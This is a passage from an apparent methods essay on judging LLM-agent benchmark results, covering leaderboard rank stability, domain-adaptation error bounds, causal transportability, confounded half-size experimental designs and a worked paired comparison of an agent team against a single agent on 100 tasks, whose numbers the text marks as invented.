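A scope statement also has to specify what a score measures. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) proposes that evaluators define the estimand, the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate, before ranking two systems. The definition includes the task mix, the grading method and any allowance for cost.

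Giving each project equal weight, rather than each task, can change how submissions rank. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and some projects supply many more than others. One submission solved 79.2% of all tasks and another solved 78.8%. When Huang gave every project equal weight, the first scored 76.8% and the second 78.0%. The intervals around these equal-weight averages run from about 69% to 83% for the first and 69% to 85% for the second, so neither order is reliable.

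Huang's procedure compares two systems at a time and assigns the first label that applies.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | At least one system has no runs on part of the task mix | Llama 3.3 has no results on one part of AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert and automatic graders choose different winners | On AgentRewardBench, experts put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, but a GPT-4o-mini judge puts GPT-4o first |
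| Underpowered | The interval for the gap includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points | 39 of the 45 pairs among SWE-bench Verified's top ten |
| Target-sensitive | The gap is clear, but another task mix reverses the winner or changes the gap by more than 2 points | One of the 45 pairs |
| Stable | None of the above | Five of the 45 pairs |

When Huang allowed for making all 45 comparisons at once, not one pair had an interval that excluded zero.

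The "stable" label does not rule out a negligible true gap. The 2-point margin applies to the estimated gap, while the interval only has to exclude zero. An estimated gap of 2.5 points with an interval from 0.2 to 4.8 would therefore qualify.

Accounting for cost can also change how systems rank. On a customer-service benchmark, Huang found that the preferred system switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o4-mini once an extra dollar per conversation was weighted the same as about 5 points of success. A multi-agent team with a higher success rate can likewise be the worse choice once cost is included.

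Changing the weights on tested tasks shows how systems compare on a different mix of those tasks, but not how they compare in a domain where nobody has run them.

### Why a bound on error gives no guarantee

Domain-adaptation theory deals with rules learned in one domain and used in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied rules that give a yes or no answer. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, they proved that the error of a rule h in a target domain T satisfies

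ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S(h) is the rule's error in the source domain S. The distance d(S, T) is based on how often two rules of the same kind disagree. It is twice the largest difference between the domains in that rate, over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule can achieve.

Suppose a developer has a rule that uses a task's features to predict whether a team will help. If the rule's source error is 10%, d is 0.4 and λ is 0.1, the rule will be wrong on at most 40% of the target tasks.

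The developer can estimate d without graded target tasks, roughly by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. But λ depends on the correct answers in the new domain. If tasks in two domains have the same measured features, d is zero. If a team also helps in one domain and hurts in the other, any rule that is right in one is wrong in the other, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft come close to this case, because their complexity scores are almost equal and teams had opposite effects on them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that bringing two domains closer together may not be enough when no rule does well on both.

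Zhang and colleagues motivate TopoPrior, their method for proposing starting teams, with a version of this bound that replaces ε_S(h) with a weighted average over the source domains. TopoPrior is trained to make the domains look alike, which addresses d but not λ.

The bound could not guarantee the accuracy of the whole system even if λ were known. The rule in the theorem acts on the numbers that encode a question and its team, but the team's actual accuracy also depends on the search that later modifies the team and on the language models that run it. Upper limits on error also cannot show which of two systems is better. If the limit is 40% for a team and 50% for a single agent, the single agent may still make fewer errors.

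### What to measure before carrying a result across

Pearl and Bareinboim ask which measurements would make an old experiment usable in a new setting. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles estimates the effect of a treatment at each age, and the population of New York is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

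Here y is the outcome, do(x) means the experimenter sets the treatment to x, z is age, and the star marks New York. The trial supplies the first factor on the right and population data supply the second, so nobody has to repeat the trial in New York. Huang's reweighting uses the same arithmetic, but Pearl and Bareinboim add the assumption that makes it valid in a new place.

For agents, x could be the choice between a team and a single agent, y success, and z whether a task splits into parallel parts. Suppose a team gains 20 points on tasks that split and loses 10 on the rest. In a study where 80% of tasks split, its average gain is 14 points. In a company where 30% split, the formula gives

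0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1

The company only has to classify its tasks, provided the effect on each type of task is the same there.

The calculation can go wrong if z is only a proxy for what matters. Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and the two cities differ in language skills. The original result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and just learn languages earlier. It may need adjusting if the cities differ in age. The researcher cannot use the recorded data to tell these cases apart, and so has to know how the difference arose. Adjusting for the number of tools in a task could go wrong in the same way if that number is only correlated with whatever makes teams fail.

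To measure something that the team itself changes, such as the number of messages, the developer would have to run the team on the new tasks, but would not necessarily have to grade the answers.

To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that may differ between the settings. They assume that unmarked mechanisms work the same way in both. The developer can correct for a different mix of tasks if the study measured the effect for each type of task. A new base model is harder to correct for because it can directly change how often each system succeeds. If every mechanism may differ, the developer can't use the old experiment and has to run a new one.

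### How a half-size experiment hides interactions

The formula requires the effect of a team at each level of z, so a study meant to support transfer has to estimate interactions separately. Studies that save money in one common way can't do this.

Researchers who want to vary domain, topology, agent count and base model, with two levels of each, need 2⁴ = 16 cells for a full experiment. They can halve that number by labelling the levels + and − and running only the eight cells in which the product of the four signs is positive.

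| Domain | Topology | Agent count | Model | Domain × topology | Agent count × model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | + | + |
| + | − | − | + | − | − |
| − | + | − | + | − | − |
| + | + | − | − | + | + |
| − | − | + | + | + | + |
| + | − | + | − | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | − | − |
| + | + | + | + | + | + |

The last two columns are identical. If the four cells marked + average 10 points more than the four marked −, the advantage of a topology may depend on the domain, or the effect of adding agents may depend on the model. The eight scores cannot separate these explanations. Two opposite interactions could also cancel out and leave no visible difference.

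The design also confounds the domain × agent count interaction with topology × model, and domain × model with topology × agent count. Running more tasks in the same eight cells would estimate each combined effect more precisely but would not separate the two interactions in it.

Running the other eight cells solves the problem. Researchers who can run only eight could fix the agent count and test every combination of the other three factors, which separates all the interactions among those three but provides no evidence about team size. Lu and Zhang's half-size experiment did not test three of its architectures on the 132 tasks outside the free set, so it cannot show whether the method's advantage on those architectures depends on the task set.

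### A local check with 100 tasks

A developer choosing between two systems can avoid most of these difficulties by testing both on the work the chosen system will do. This test only has to compare two systems in one setting, whereas Patel and colleagues' predictive validity describes how well a benchmark's rankings carry over to other settings.

Suppose the developer draws 100 tasks at random from recent work, fixes the grading rules in advance, and runs a team and a single agent on every task with the same base model and token budget. The results below are invented for this example.

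| | Single agent succeeds | Single agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Team succeeds | 35 | 25 |
| Team fails | 10 | 30 |

The team solves 60 tasks and the single agent 45. The 65 tasks on which they agree do not affect the difference, so the gain is 25 − 10 = 15 tasks, or 15 percentage points. If b is the number only the team solves, c the number only the single agent solves and n the number of tasks, the standard error of the gain is

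√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(35 − 2.25) / 100 ≈ 0.057

A 95% interval is therefore 15 ± 11 points, or about 4 to 26. Ignoring the pairing would give a wider interval, from about 1 to 29.

This result supports using this team instead of this single agent for similar work, with the same model, tools and budget. It does not show that the team is at least 5 points better, because the interval includes smaller gains. If extra delay or maintenance makes a gain under 5 points worthless, the developer needs to test on more tasks. Halving the width of the interval takes about 400 tasks.

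The check cannot show which part of the team helped or how a different team would perform. It also assumes that the developer chose the team beforehand. A developer who tried several teams and kept the best needs fresh tasks to measure that team's gain.

The average may also hide an interaction. Suppose 60 of the tasks split into parallel parts and 40 do not.

| Type of task | Only the team succeeds | Only the single agent succeeds | Gain | 95% interval |
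|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits (60 tasks) | 22 | 2 | +33 points | +20 to +47 |
| Does not split (40 tasks) | 3 | 8 | −12.5 points | −28 to +3 |

With these estimates, the team breaks even when about 27% of tasks can be split. The developer could use the team only for tasks that can be split, but should first confirm the loss on the others, because the interval for that loss includes zero.

A change to the base model, prompts, tools, budget or software framework is a reason to repeat the check with both systems. If only the mix of tasks changes, the developer can first recalculate the average from the two gains in the table, but an unfamiliar type of task calls for new runs.
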